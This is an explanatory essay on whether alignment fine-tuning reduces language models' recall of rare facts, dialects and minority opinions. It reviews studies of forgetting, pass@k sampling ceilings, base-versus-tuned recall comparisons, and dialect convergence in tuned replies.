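# Does alignment fine-tuning erode rare and minority knowledge in language models?

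## What would it mean for fine-tuning to erode knowledge?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Developers build one in two steps, pretraining and post-training. In pretraining, they run the network over trillions of tokens of web pages, books, code and scientific papers, and adjust its internal numbers, called weights, to improve its predictions. This produces a base model. Post-training is everything done afterwards to turn the base model into an assistant, and it produces a tuned model. Alignment fine-tuning is the part of post-training that teaches a model to follow instructions and to meet human preferences and safety rules.

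Pretraining text covers many subjects that few people write about, such as minor nineteenth-century officials, regional dialects, the rites of small religions, and opinions that most people reject. Post-training uses much less text, written by people with a fairly definite idea of a good answer, and it may erode some of what the model learned in pretraining. Whether it does depends on what counts as a loss, because a model can hold a fact in its weights and still almost never produce it.

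### From base model to assistant

Most developers keep the details of this process private, but the Allen Institute for AI published the data, code and intermediate versions of its *Olmo 3* models (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), which have 7 and 32 billion parameters (weights). It trained the base models on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of general text, then 100 billion tokens of "midtraining" data with more mathematics, code and question-answering, and then 50 or 100 billion tokens that included many long documents. Three rounds of post-training followed. For the larger model, the base stages took about 47 days and post-training about nine.

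A base model continues the text it is given, even when that text is a request. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) asked OpenAI's GPT-3 in French for a short story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece. GPT-3 produced three more story assignments, as though continuing a worksheet. InstructGPT, their tuned version of the same model, wrote the story.

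Alignment fine-tuning usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Developers collect prompts with example answers and train the model to predict those answers, much as they earlier trained it to predict web text. The SFT set for InstructGPT had about 13,000 prompts. This training makes the model more likely to produce answers that match the examples in tone, length and content, but the examples don't directly reinforce anything they leave out.

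Preference training uses judgments about which of two answers is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the version used to train InstructGPT, contractors ranked the model's answers to about 33,000 prompts. Ouyang and colleagues trained a second network, the reward model, to predict those rankings, then adjusted the language model on a further 31,000 prompts so that its answers scored higher. Developers often add a KL penalty, which lowers the score as the model's output probabilities move away from those of a reference model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the same kind of comparisons but, as *InstructionCP* (2024) explains, does not learn a separate reward. Both methods depend a good deal on who does the judging. OpenAI's judges were about 40 contractors, mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia, who agreed with one another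 about 73% of the time.

In the third method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program scores the model's answers. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual set-up, in which a checker returns 1 if the final answer is exactly right and 0 otherwise, and training raises the average score. This suits mathematics and code, but no such checker exists for a poem in dialect or a view on inheritance tax. RLVR can therefore affect such content only as a side effect.

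### What sits in the long tail

A few facts, language forms and views appear constantly in a model's training text. The many that each appear rarely make up the long tail. Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, sort it by language and dialect, culture, specialist field and time, and note that researchers have no agreed definition. Four kinds of content matter for studying the effects of fine-tuning: rare facts, dialects, niche traditions and minority opinions. They overlap (the date of a village festival is a rare fact about a niche tradition), but each needs its own measurement.

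Rare facts, unlike minority knowledge, have right answers. For example, a lower court has one filing deadline, and an obscure band had one record label at a given time. If fine-tuning makes the right answer less probable, we can count that as a loss of knowledge without arguing about whether the knowledge was worth having.

Fine-tuning could change how a model handles a dialect in several ways. The tuned model might understand questions in African American English less well than its base model did, write the dialect less convincingly, or keep both abilities but reply in standard English unless the user asks otherwise. A comprehension test would not detect the last of these changes.

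The loss of niche traditions is even harder to detect, because it may not show in any single answer. A model that responds to "describe a wedding" with a white dress and a tiered cake has made no mistake. But if it gives that answer 99 times in 100, and its base model gave it 60 times in 100, other kinds of wedding have almost disappeared from its answers. Researchers can only see this by sampling many answers and counting them.

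Measuring the loss of minority opinions also requires choosing a baseline. Suppose 15% of a population hold some view, and a base model expresses it in 5% of its answers and the tuned model in 2%. The tuned model under-represents the view by 3 percentage points relative to the base model and by 13 relative to the population. Neither baseline is neutral, because the base model reflects who writes on the internet and a survey reflects whom the pollster asked and how. Developers also intend some views, such as false or hateful ones, to become less common in the model's answers. For opinions, then, "loss" can only describe a shift in a distribution, and whether the shift is bad needs a separate argument.

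Fine-tuning can erode only knowledge that the base model had, so weak performance on rare facts is not enough to show erosion. Badhe and colleagues trace much of this weakness to pretraining, where a rare fact produces only a few small adjustments to the weights, and later adjustments from more common material tend to overwrite them.

### Stored, reachable and default

Knowledge is *stored* if the model's weights encode it, even if the model never produces it. It is *reachable* if some prompt, or enough repeated sampling, brings it out, and it is the *default* if the model gives it when asked in the ordinary way. Suppression makes knowledge less reachable or stops it from being the default but leaves it stored, while deletion removes it from the weights.

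A language model normally chooses each token at random according to the probabilities it assigns, so the same question can get different answers. Suppose, for example, that the question is where a little-known composer was born, and the right town has a probability *p* of 30% in the base model and 2% in the tuned one. The chance that at least one of *k* independent samples contains the right town is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

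| | 1 sample | 8 samples | 64 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 30% | 94% | over 99.9% |
| Tuned model | 2% | 15% | 73% |
| Blind guess among 30 towns | 3% | 24% | 89% |

A user who asks once will conclude that the tuned model has lost almost all knowledge of the composer, while a researcher who draws 64 samples will find the town most of the time and report a moderate decline. Both measurements are correct, because the model no longer gives the fact by default but can still produce it with more sampling. The table's first two rows don't show that the weights have lost any information.

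The *sampling ceiling*, called pass@*k* in the literature, is the share of questions in a test set for which at least one of *k* sampled answers is correct. In practice, researchers draw a larger number of answers, *n*, for each question, count the number that are correct, *c*, and calculate the chance that a random subset of *k* includes a correct one. *LUMOS* (2026) gives the standard formula, 1 − C(*n*−*c*, *k*)/C(*n*, *k*), where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to pick *b* items from *a*.

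The third row of the table shows that this measure can reward guessing. Someone who knows nothing but can narrow the answer to 30 towns beats the tuned model at every sample size. *Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) reports the same problem on a set of probability exercises whose test answers took only 30 possible values. Given 8,192 attempts per exercise, the starting model solved all of them. Multiple choice is worse, because with four options, eight blind guesses include the right one 90% of the time. For this reason, *INFUSER* (2026), a paper on training models to reason, leaves pure multiple-choice tests out of its sampling curves.

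As a complement to pass@*k*, Dragoi and colleagues propose Cover@τ, the share of questions that a model gets right in at least a fraction τ of its samples. With τ at 20%, the composer question counts for the base model but not for the tuned one, regardless of the number of samples. They also prove that pass@*k* is a weighted average of Cover@τ over all thresholds, with weight *k*(1 − τ)^(*k*−1). At *k* = 64, half of that weight falls on thresholds below about 1.1%. At large *k*, a high pass@*k* therefore mostly reflects correct answers that the model rarely gives. This makes pass@*k* a poor measure of dependable skill but better suited to studying what survives in the tail, provided there are too many possible answers for the model to guess the right one.

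The ceiling can also underestimate what a model knows. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) put about 1,700 factual questions to three tuned open models and sampled 1,000 answers to each question. They also trained a simple classifier to judge from a model's internal activity whether a proposed answer was correct. For 9% of the questions, the classifier scored the true answer above every wrong candidate even though the model had not produced it once in 1,000 tries. This is a generous notion of knowing, because recognising a supplied answer is easier than coming up with it. Still, a sampling ceiling of zero does not establish that the knowledge was deleted. Testing for deletion directly requires working on the model's weights or training it further.

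A third approach uses only the model's answers and varies the question. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. It counted a fact as encoded if a model could supply it when shown the passage leading up to it, and as known only if the model answered four questions about it, two of them reversed (for example, asking which band first played at a certain club when the source says where the band first played). In each case, more than half of the gradable answers had to be right. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encoded 95–98% of the facts but failed to recall 25–33% of them when answering without intermediate reasoning. The gap between popular and long-tail facts was a few percentage points for encoding but often exceeded 25% for recall. This is good evidence that rare facts can be stored but hard to recall in the strongest models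 of the time. The study cannot show whether fine-tuning made them hard to recall, because it had no base versions of those two models to compare.

### Comparing like with like

To attribute a loss of knowledge to post-training, a researcher needs to compare the tuned model with the base model it came from. Models from different families were pretrained on different text, and that alone could explain any gap in rare knowledge.

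Another difficulty is deciding how to prompt the models. Base models do best with a few worked examples in the prompt, which show them what sort of text to continue. Tuned models are trained with a chat template, the fixed markers that separate the user's turn from the assistant's. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) gave the base models examples, solely to teach the answer format, and used chat templates for the tuned models where available. Yue and colleagues used the same prompt, without examples, for both kinds of model, because they thought examples might teach the base model to reason. They report that their base models often produced badly formatted or nonsensical text as a result, but also gave some correct answers when sampled enough times.

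The choice of prompt format matters a good deal. *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (2026) gave models eight worked examples and drew 20 samples per question on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The base version of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 reached 95.4% and the tuned version 91.5%. On a harder test, MATH-500, tuning raised a 3-billion-parameter Llama's score from 29.0% to 67.2%. Neither way of prompting is entirely fair. Using a format suited to each model gives it its best chance but changes both the model and the prompt, while identical prompts keep the wording fixed but put the base model at a disadvantage. A loss that appears under both methods is much harder to attribute to formatting.

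As a partial compromise, *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) compares the base and tuned versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama using the same phrasing, but keeps the chat template for the tuned one. The parts of the network that retrieve answers had almost identical effects in both versions, averaging 0.118 and 0.117 for the ten strongest. This is evidence against wholesale damage to retrieval, but the comparison used only questions that worked for both versions, which may exclude those the tuned model can no longer answer.

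Formatting can also lower a model's score without affecting its knowledge. In one of Ettinger and colleagues' trials, adding special chat markers to the midtraining data lowered a model's GSM8K score from 49.43% to zero, because the model began including the markers in its answers and the scoring program could no longer read those answers. With the same template in ordinary text, the score was 46.02%. Harmon and colleagues saw milder cases, including models trained on code that put their answers inside a program. They caution that what they measure as forgetting may be a failure to elicit the answer.

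Average accuracy can also hide losses, because gains on other questions offset them. Harmon and colleagues therefore count the questions that go from right to wrong separately from those that go from wrong to right, since remembering one president does not make up for forgetting another. They then correct for lucky guesses. If a model either knows an answer or guesses evenly among *m* options, and its accuracy is *a*, then lucky guesses make up (1 − *a*)/(*m* − 1) of all its answers. A score of 70% on four-option questions thus includes about 10 points from lucky guesses and 60 from knowledge. Without the correction, comparing two programs that both guess at random on two-option questions would appear to show 25% forgetting. Real models do not guess evenly, so the correction is approximate.

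Accuracy, even when corrected, only covers content that has right answers. It needs to be supplemented with a measure of output diversity, which is how much a model's sampled answers to one prompt differ from each other. *LUMOS* notes that pass@*k* does not account for this. Two models that always name a genuine folk tale are equally accurate, even if one draws on sixty tales and the other on three. Diversity can't replace accuracy, because a model that outputs noise is also extremely diverse.

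A subtler confound is that many developers now mix instruction data, meaning questions paired with good answers, into the late pretraining of the base model itself. In *Index SLM Technical Report*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the effect on a 1.9-billion-parameter model from the Chinese video company Bilibili. They finished its pretraining twice from the same checkpoint, with 7% instruction data as the only difference. Adding the instruction data raised the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, from 43.75 to 51.21, but lowered the score on HellaSwag, a test of commonsense sentence completion, from 63.21 to 57.80. The two base models they released average 50.61 and 64.92 over six tests. In the Olmo 3 project, the gain from instruction data and reasoning examples was smaller, from 48.8 to 50.7, but the developers added them deliberately.

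*On the Methodological Pitfalls of Evaluating Base LLMs for Reasoning* (2025) calls the boundary between base and fine-tuned models fuzzy. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) says that recent base models such as Llama may have trained on the output of other language models, and treats OpenAI's older davinci-002 as relatively uncontaminated. If some narrowing happened before a developer released the "base" model, comparing it with the tuned version will understate the total.

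Researchers often cannot compare a frontier model with its base model, because the leading laboratories do not release the base models. Some open releases lack one too, including Qwen 3 32B, as Ettinger and colleagues point out. Most of the direct evidence therefore comes from open models of up to about 32 billion parameters.

### The alignment tax and the LIMA claim

Evidence that alignment fine-tuning can make models worse at some tasks goes back to InstructGPT. People preferred its answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time, but Ouyang and colleagues found that RLHF had lowered performance on two reading tests (SQuAD and DROP), on HellaSwag and on French-to-English translation. They called this an "alignment tax". Mixing ordinary pretraining updates into the RLHF stage reversed much of the loss and raised HellaSwag performance above GPT-3's level, though DROP, SQuAD and translation still lagged.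 A stronger KL penalty worked less well. None of these tests requires knowledge of rare facts, and in the reading tests the answer is in the passage. These results show that RLHF can damage skills it does not train, but they don't show whether it erodes rare knowledge.

A year later, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) argued nearly the opposite in *LIMA*. Their Superficial Alignment Hypothesis holds that nearly everything a model knows and can do comes from pretraining, and that alignment only shows it which of the many formats it has seen to use in replying to people. To test this, they tuned a 65-billion-parameter Llama on 1,000 carefully chosen examples, with no preference training. On 300 prompts, people rated its answers as good as or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases, and as good as or better than those of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, in 65%.

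Many readers take LIMA as reassurance that tuning leaves knowledge alone. I think that goes further than the experiment does.

 NOTE_PLACEHOLDER

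## Do tuned models recall fewer facts, especially rare ones?

LIMA's raters compared whole answers from different assistants. Their ratings show which answers people preferred, but not whether the tuned Llama could still recall every fact its base model could. Testing that requires asking both models the same questions.

Researchers who have compared base and instruction-tuned models find that the tuned models get some questions wrong that their base models got right, usually between 7% and 13% of the test, and get a similar number right that their base models got wrong. When models had to produce exact facts unaided, the net loss was large for Google's Gemma 3 models and close to zero for two others. It is much less clear whether tuning harms recall of rare facts more than common ones, because the main studies do not sort their facts by rarity.

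### Counting the answers that change

Harmon and colleagues made the broadest comparison, using about 100 sub-benchmarks, most of them multiple-choice, to test nearly 30 pairs of models. Each pair is one model before and after some stage of training.

Their correction for luck estimates how many lucky guesses before training fail the second time. It multiplies the share of lucky guesses by the model's error rate after training, and they subtract the result from *F*, the raw share of questions that went from right to wrong:

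adjusted forgetting = *F* − [(1 − *a*₁)/(*m* − 1)] × (1 − *a*₂)

Here *a*₁ and *a*₂ are the accuracies before and after training, and *m* is the number of options. A negative result counts as zero. Suppose accuracy on a four-option test falls from 80% to 70%, and 10% of the questions go from right to wrong. Lucky guesses were 0.20/3 of the original answers, or 6.7%. Multiplying by 0.30, the error rate after training, gives 2%, and subtracting that from 10% leaves an adjusted figure of 8%. The paper gives "about 6%" for the same example in both the preprint and the published version, which doesn't follow from the formula and looks like a slip.

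A more serious worry is that the correction may be too small. A model that knows 73.3% of the answers and guesses at the rest would have 80% accuracy. If it took the test twice with no training in between, it would guess right the first time and wrong the second on 5% of the questions, but the formula would subtract only 1.3%. The corrected estimate would be 3.7% forgetting, even though the model had forgotten nothing. This happens because the formula applies the overall error rate of 20% to questions on which the model is guessing and will be wrong 75% of the time.

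Real models seem to be less erratic than this. Harmon and colleagues ran each test with at least three random seeds, and the overall pattern hardly changed when they counted only questions on which two runs agreed. Their data also include a rough control, INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model that extra reinforcement learning apparently altered very little. Its measured forgetting was 1.3%. Weaker models guess more, so their results are probably noisier. Noise could explain a few points of forgetting in a small model, but it would be hard to explain 15 points.

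The table gives the adjusted results for ordinary instruction tuning, as percentages of all questions in each group.

| | Qwen 2.5 3B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen 2.5 14B | Qwen 2.5 32B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All questions, lost | 8.5 | 8.2 | 8.0 | 6.7 | 10.8 |
| All questions, gained | 10.5 | 11.0 | 8.9 | 8.2 | 11.4 |
| "Culture", lost | 11.7 | 16.5 | 14.0 | 15.2 | 25.3 |
| "Culture", gained | 7.9 | 5.2 | 5.3 | 3.0 | 3.9 |
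| "Knowledge", lost | 6.8 | 15.0 | 23.4 | 15.3 | 20.6 |
| "Knowledge", gained | 13.3 | 7.5 | 5.1 | 7.7 | 10.8 |
| "Liberal arts", lost | 8.7 | 6.6 | 5.3 | 5.3 | 7.6 |
| "Liberal arts", gained | 7.2 | 5.7 | 5.6 | 4.6 | 9.8 |

Harmon and colleagues call forgetting low if it is under 10%, moderate at 10–20% and high above 20%. By that standard, overall forgetting is low to moderate, and gains outweigh it in all five models. Average scores would show the 32-billion-parameter Qwen improving slightly but hide the 6.7% of questions it could no longer answer.

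Larger models forget less overall. The first row understates this trend, because larger models have more to forget. After the correction for guessing, the smallest Qwen base model recalled 50% of the answers and the largest 72%, so they lost about 17% and 9% of those answers in tuning. The "culture" and "knowledge" groups are exceptions, as Qwen's losses in both were higher at 32 billion parameters than at 3 billion.

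### What the spikes measure

Despite their names, the "Culture" and "Knowledge" groups do not seem to test long-tail content. In the two "Culture" tasks, the model judges whether a sentence about sport is plausible and picks a film similar to those on a list. "Knowledge" combines two general sections of MMLU with comprehension questions about short stories and an exercise in counting objects. A model could do badly on all of these without losing any rare facts. The tasks also do not measure knowledge of minority cultures, which needs separate tests.

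The prompts may have caused part of the spike in "culture", because only the base models were given worked examples. This should matter little on an ordinary history question, but it could matter a lot on the sports task, where the examples show what the test counts as plausible. Harmon and colleagues also compared the Qwen 2.5 base models with versions that had further pretraining on code, and gave both worked examples. The spike in "culture" was smaller in that comparison, with losses of 9–12% against 6–8% overall.

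The "liberal arts" group, which covers history, geography, law, world religions and similar MMLU subjects, is a better guide to factual knowledge. Losses were 5–9%, with gains of roughly the same size, and losses were smaller in larger models. This is fairly good evidence that instruction tuning leaves textbook knowledge mostly intact, with two reservations.

MMLU scores could hide a loss of recall in the tuned models for two reasons. First, a multiple-choice question includes the right answer, so the model only has to recognize it. A tuned model might still pick the correct date of a treaty from four options after it had lost the ability to supply the date itself. Second, the base models answered MMLU directly, whereas the tuned models reasoned first, and reasoning helps recall. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, Ma and Hewitt (2026) tested OpenAI's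 GPT-OSS-20B on TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions without answer options. The model recalled 60.1% of the answers when it could reason and 45.2% when it had to answer immediately. A benefit anywhere near that size could hide a substantial loss of direct recall.

Narrower training did much more damage. OpenMath2, an 8-billion-parameter Llama trained on mathematics, lost 28.8% of all questions and gained 4.2%, and in "liberal arts" it lost 32.1%. Two Nemotron models trained to reason about code lost 15–18%. OpenThinker2, trained on a broader mixture of reasoning data, lost 2.9%, and two models trained on the small LIMO set of reasoning examples lost 3% or less. Some of the narrow models' losses were failures to follow instructions, such as answering with a number when the test required a letter. Still, the general pattern fits the LIMA result reasonably well. A small amount of tuning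 leaves most knowledge intact, but this isn't true of all tuning.

The evidence is mixed on which kind of training causes the harm. Harmon and colleagues found no systematic difference between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, whereas *Retaining by Doing*, which compared the two methods directly on Llama and Qwen models, reports less forgetting with reinforcement learning. A direct comparison suits the question better than a comparison of finished models from different developers, which differ in their data as well as their training method. In *CapTrack*, a study of models with up to 80 billion parameters, Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) found that instruction tuning changed models' abilities most. Preference training changed them less and sometimes recovered part of what instruction tuning had lost.

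### The instruction tax

The most direct evidence on unaided recall comes from an entry to LM-KBC 2026, a competition in which a language model is given a subject and a relation and must list every valid answer from memory. The correct answer for the city where Albert Einstein died is Princeton, and for the city where Barack Obama died it is an empty list. Entrants may use models of up to 32 billion parameters but may not fine-tune them or let them search for information. Two of the six relations, area and seating capacity, are numerical, and an answer to these counts as correct if it is within 5% of the true figure.

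Khalil and Mourad (2026), in *The Instruction Tax on Factual Recall*, needed a quick way to choose a model. They took 100 questions about areas, worded each one several ways, and sampled 8 to 12 answers. A model scored a point if its most frequent answer was right. They also recorded the sampling ceiling. The base models received unfinished sentences such as "The area of X is". The tuned models received the questions through their chat template and, in a separate run, the same unfinished sentences.

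The last column of the table comes from a later, larger test. Khalil and Mourad ran their whole competition system on the base and tuned weights of each family, using the same method and number of samples, and scored both on the official 475-question test. The column shows how much lower the tuned weights scored than the base weights, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| | Base, sentence | Tuned, chat | Tuned, sentence | Ceiling, base → tuned | Cost in full system |
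|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.88 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.95 → 0.69 | 0.085 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.72 | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.84 → 0.47 | 0.085 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.90 → 0.87 | 0.016 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.82 → 0.77 | 0.000 |

The larger Gemma 3 gave 88 correct answers out of 100 before tuning and 59 after. Giving the tuned model the base model's prompt did not help, so the loss must come from the tuned weights. Khalil and Mourad also gave the tuned model a more elaborate chat system, with example answers, varied hints and a yes-or-no check on each candidate. It scored 0.568 on the official test, while the base model with its plainer prompts scored 0.684 and did better on every relation.

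For the other two models, a gap of 0.08 on 100 questions could easily be chance, and in the full system the gap almost disappeared for Mistral-Nemo and vanished for Gemma 2. The effect of instruction tuning therefore varies between models. The two 27-billion-parameter Gemma models come from the same company, one generation apart, yet only one showed a detectable loss, which was considerable. Khalil and Mourad attribute the difference to the tuning process. That is plausible, but the two generations also had different pretraining, and four families are too few to separate the possible causes.

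Their results also show that comparing models from different families would be misleading. Mistral Small 3.2, a tuned model with 24 billion parameters, scored 0.72 on the area questions, the same as the untuned Gemma 2. Someone who saw only those two scores would conclude that tuning does not reduce recall.

Harmon and colleagues found milder losses in "liberal arts", but they tested Qwen and Llama models and mostly asked them to recognise answers, while Khalil and Mourad tested Gemma and Mistral models and asked for exact figures. Either difference could explain the gap, so the two results don't really conflict. Running the area questions on Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1, whose base versions are public, would help show which difference is responsible.

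### Did Gemma 3 forget the areas?

Khalil and Mourad conclude from the lower ceiling that "the tuned model forgot facts it learned". Their data support only the weaker claim that the tuned model became much less likely to state those facts.

A ceiling based on 8 to 12 samples can't distinguish a fact that tuning removed from one that tuning made unlikely. If the right figure has a 5% chance of appearing in each answer, it will appear in none of ten answers about 60% of the time. Tuning could easily make a fact unlikely by concentrating the model's probability on one wrong figure. The right figure would then drop out of a small sample even if the weights still encoded it. The paper is also inconsistent about whether the tuned models' ceilings come from the chat prompt or from the unfinished sentences.

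A smaller weakness, which Khalil and Mourad acknowledge, is that they chose each model's best wording using the same 100 questions on which they report its score. This raises all the scores a little, especially for models that are sensitive to wording. The effect could not plausibly produce a gap of 0.29, and the full system, which they fitted on separate training questions, shows a loss for the same two models.

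Tuned Gemma 3 gives a worse answer when a user asks for the area of a lake, whether or not it still stores the fact. But people can recover the fact only if the model still stores it, and a different kind of experiment provides weak evidence about whether it does.

### Training that raises recall

In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to make models better at recalling facts. They started from tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 2 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B, asked them factual questions and told them to answer immediately, without reasoning. The model gave five answers to each question, and a larger model marked each one right or wrong. Training then made answers that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. Yang and colleagues removed every test question that asked for the same fact as a training question, so the models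 could not learn the test answers during training.

Accuracy rose on three of the four question sets. Averaged over the three models, it went from 55.9% to 65.2% on TriviaQA, from 24.8% to 39.1% on Natural Questions (real Google searches), and from 20.5% to 27.1% on PopQA (which includes many little-known subjects). It stayed at about 4% on SimpleQA, a set of very hard questions. The average relative gain over all twelve combinations of model and question set was 27%, or about 36% without SimpleQA. Larger models also improved, with a 72-billion-parameter Qwen going from 34.6% to 49.6% on Natural Questions.

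The training did not supply the test facts, so the models must already have contained most of what they newly recalled. Yang and colleagues drew 128 sample answers per question from each model before the extra training, and looked at the questions where the model's most likely answer was wrong. Training corrected about 52% of these questions when the right answer had appeared in 9 to 16 of the samples, and about 84% when it had appeared in 65 or more. After training, one or two samples per question produced as many right answers as 16 or 32 had before. With 256 samples, the original models nearly matched the trained ones. The training had mostly turned unlikely right answers into the most likely ones, and had added little that the original models could not produce with enough samples.

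Voting does not achieve the same thing. Taking the most common of 32 answers from the original models brought only marginal gains, and raising the number to 64 made no meaningful difference. This makes sense, because more samples only give a better estimate of which answer the model produces most often, which doesn't help if that answer is wrong.

On Natural Questions, training corrected the model's answers to 6–13% of the questions whose right answer had not appeared in any of the 128 samples, even though no one had taught it those answers. This is the result most relevant to Gemma 3, because it makes an answer's absence from ten samples weak evidence of forgetting. These questions were also the most useful to train on. They made up about 18% of the training data, but training on them alone produced about 83% of the full gain. The right answers turned up occasionally over many rounds of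 sampling, and training reinforced them each time.

Some of the improvement is probably not recall. A model that trains on 10,000 questions from one collection also learns what kind of answer is counted as correct, such as how specific a place or date should be. Ma and Hewitt used a similar method, with reasoning allowed, to train GPT-OSS-20B on TriviaQA. The share of answers that matched the reference exactly rose from 36.5% to 63.6%. Under a more forgiving measure, which extracts the answer from the text around it, the share rose from 60.1% to 70.0%, so well over half of the apparent gain came from how the model presented its answers.

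Yang and colleagues have a partial defence, because their marking model grades answers on meaning, not exact wording. It agreed with human markers on 92% of 200 answers and never accepted an answer that they rejected. Training on one question set also improved scores on the others, apart from SimpleQA, which would be surprising if the models had learned only the habits of one set. Ma and Hewitt saw less transfer, but their model still gained 4.2 points on Natural Questions without training on it. Better recall seems to account for part of the improvement, but exactly how much is uncertain.

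Neither paper shows that a tuned model can recall more than its base model. In both, "base" means the model before the paper's own training, and that model had already been through post-training. If instruction tuning had reduced Llama 3.1's recall on PopQA, Yang and colleagues' training might have improved on the original recall or only restored what was lost, and their figures would look the same. The true base versions of all three of their models are public, so another researcher could settle this by testing them on the same questions.

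The two papers establish that post-training can raise or lower recall. Rewarding correct facts raises it, but ordinary alignment fine-tuning rewards answers that people like, and recall can fall unnoticed.

### Are rare facts hit harder?

Across Khalil and Mourad's six relations, the results do not fit neatly with the idea that tuning mainly damages rare facts, though two of the relations match it well. Almost every country's neighbours appear in thousands of documents, while the area of Vygozero, a lake in northern Russia, appears in few. The base model outscored the tuned one by only 0.012 on borders but by 0.203 on areas. These scores are for Gemma 3 27B on the official test, with the tuned model using the elaborate chat system, so they reflect differences in prompting as well as in weights. The last column shows the base model's lead as a share of the gap between the tuned model's score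 and a perfect score.

| Relation | Tuned | Base | Gap | Share of shortfall made up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area | 0.617 | 0.820 | 0.203 | 53% |
| Seating capacity | 0.160 | 0.316 | 0.156 | 19% |
| City of death | 0.480 | 0.570 | 0.090 | 17% |
| Stock exchange listing | 0.784 | 0.872 | 0.088 | 41% |
| Award winners | 0.271 | 0.338 | 0.067 | 9% |
| Land borders | 0.946 | 0.958 | 0.012 | 22% |

The tuned model already scored 0.946 on borders, so the base model could not have beaten it by more than 0.054. As a share of the largest gap possible, the gap for borders is slightly larger than the one for seating capacities, which are surely more obscure facts. The two largest absolute gaps are also for the two relations with numerical answers, and tuning might affect numbers differently from names. Scores on three of the other relations depend partly on whether the model gives no answer when it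 should. About 40% of the people in the city-of-death questions are still alive, and a model that names a city for them scores zero on those questions, however good its recall is.

The question sets Yang and colleagues used are no more conclusive. PopQA comes closest to testing rare facts, and the models did improve on it, but ordinary supervised fine-tuning achieved about four-fifths of the same gain, although it barely helped on Natural Questions. PopQA builds its questions from a few templates, such as asking for a person's occupation, so a model could improve by learning which answers are common, without recalling anything more about the person. On SimpleQA, where the models began at around 4%, correct answers were too infrequent for the training to reinforce. Ma and Hewitt's model rose from 3.5% to 4.1% on the same set, which was not statistically significant. The method appears to help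 models recall facts that are hard to retrieve, but not most of the hardest ones, possibly because models of this size never learned them.

None of these experiments compares a base model with its tuned version on facts grouped by how well known their subjects are. PopQA would suit this comparison because it includes the popularity of each subject. Calderon and colleagues separated popular facts from obscure ones, but they had no base versions of the frontier models they tested.

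Such a study would also have to choose its measure carefully. Suppose tuning cuts the odds of a correct answer to a third of their original value for every fact.

| | Before | After | Points lost | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known fact | 95% | 86% | 9 | 9% |
| Fairly obscure fact | 50% | 25% | 25 | 50% |
| Very obscure fact | 5% | 1.7% | 3.3 | 66% |

The very obscure fact loses the fewest percentage points but the largest share of its original probability. A researcher could report either result from the same data, and neither would mean that tuning had treated rare facts differently. An ordinary user would be most likely to notice an evenly spread loss in the middle of the popularity range. The well-known fact is still the model's most likely answer, and the very obscure one probably never was, but the fairly obscure fact is the one most likely to fall behind a wrong answer.

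## What happens to dialects and smaller languages?

Factual tests miss most of what tuning does to dialects, because an answer can have every fact right and still be in the wrong dialect. Tuned models usually reply in the standard form of a language, even to users who write in a dialect. They generally understand the dialect, and some can produce a fair amount of it when a user asks for it by name, so it is still at least partly accessible.

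Smaller languages have done better than dialects. Post-training on mostly English data has raised scores in many of these languages, though usually by less than in English. Scores in a few, such as Bengali, have fallen on some tests.

### Ten lineages, stage by stage

The most detailed evidence on dialects comes from Kou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Answering in the User's Variety*. They studied ten lineages of open models, each made up of a base model and the successive tuned versions developers built from it. They wrote 287 requests for advice, explanations, small talk and so on, and put each one into Standard American English and six other varieties: British, Australian, African American English (AAE), Singlish, Nigerian Pidgin and Appalachian English. They also wrote an informal and a formal version in standard English. In one AAE request, the user has a sister "who keep dragging me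 to the movies" and asks whether "y'all" have any tips. The standard version has "keeps" and "you".

To measure how far replies match the user, Kou and colleagues counted dialect features. The density of a text is the number of times it uses a feature, divided by the number of places where it could have. A text with ten such places and three actual uses has a density of 0.3. The convergence ratio compares the replies with the requests:

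convergence ratio = (density in replies to dialect requests − density in replies to standard requests) / (density in dialect requests − density in standard requests)

A ratio of 1 means the two sets of replies differ as much as the two sets of requests do, and a ratio of 0 means the replies don't differ at all. If the requests differ by 0.40 and the replies by 0.04, the ratio is 0.1. Wording copied from the request does not count. For British spelling and Singlish, many replies had too few places where a feature could occur, so Kou and colleagues used features per 100 words instead of densities.

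The table shows results for OLMo 2 7B, a predecessor of the Olmo 3 models. The researchers prompted the base model in three ways: with the bare request as text to continue, with the chat template, and with a transcript that introduced a conversation between a user and "a helpful assistant". The last row uses 225 real AAE tweets with human translations into standard English.

| | Base, bare request | Base, chat template | Base, transcript | After SFT | After DPO | After RLVR |
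|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British spelling | 0.136 | 0.174 | 0.171 | 0.120 | 0.058 | 0.060 |
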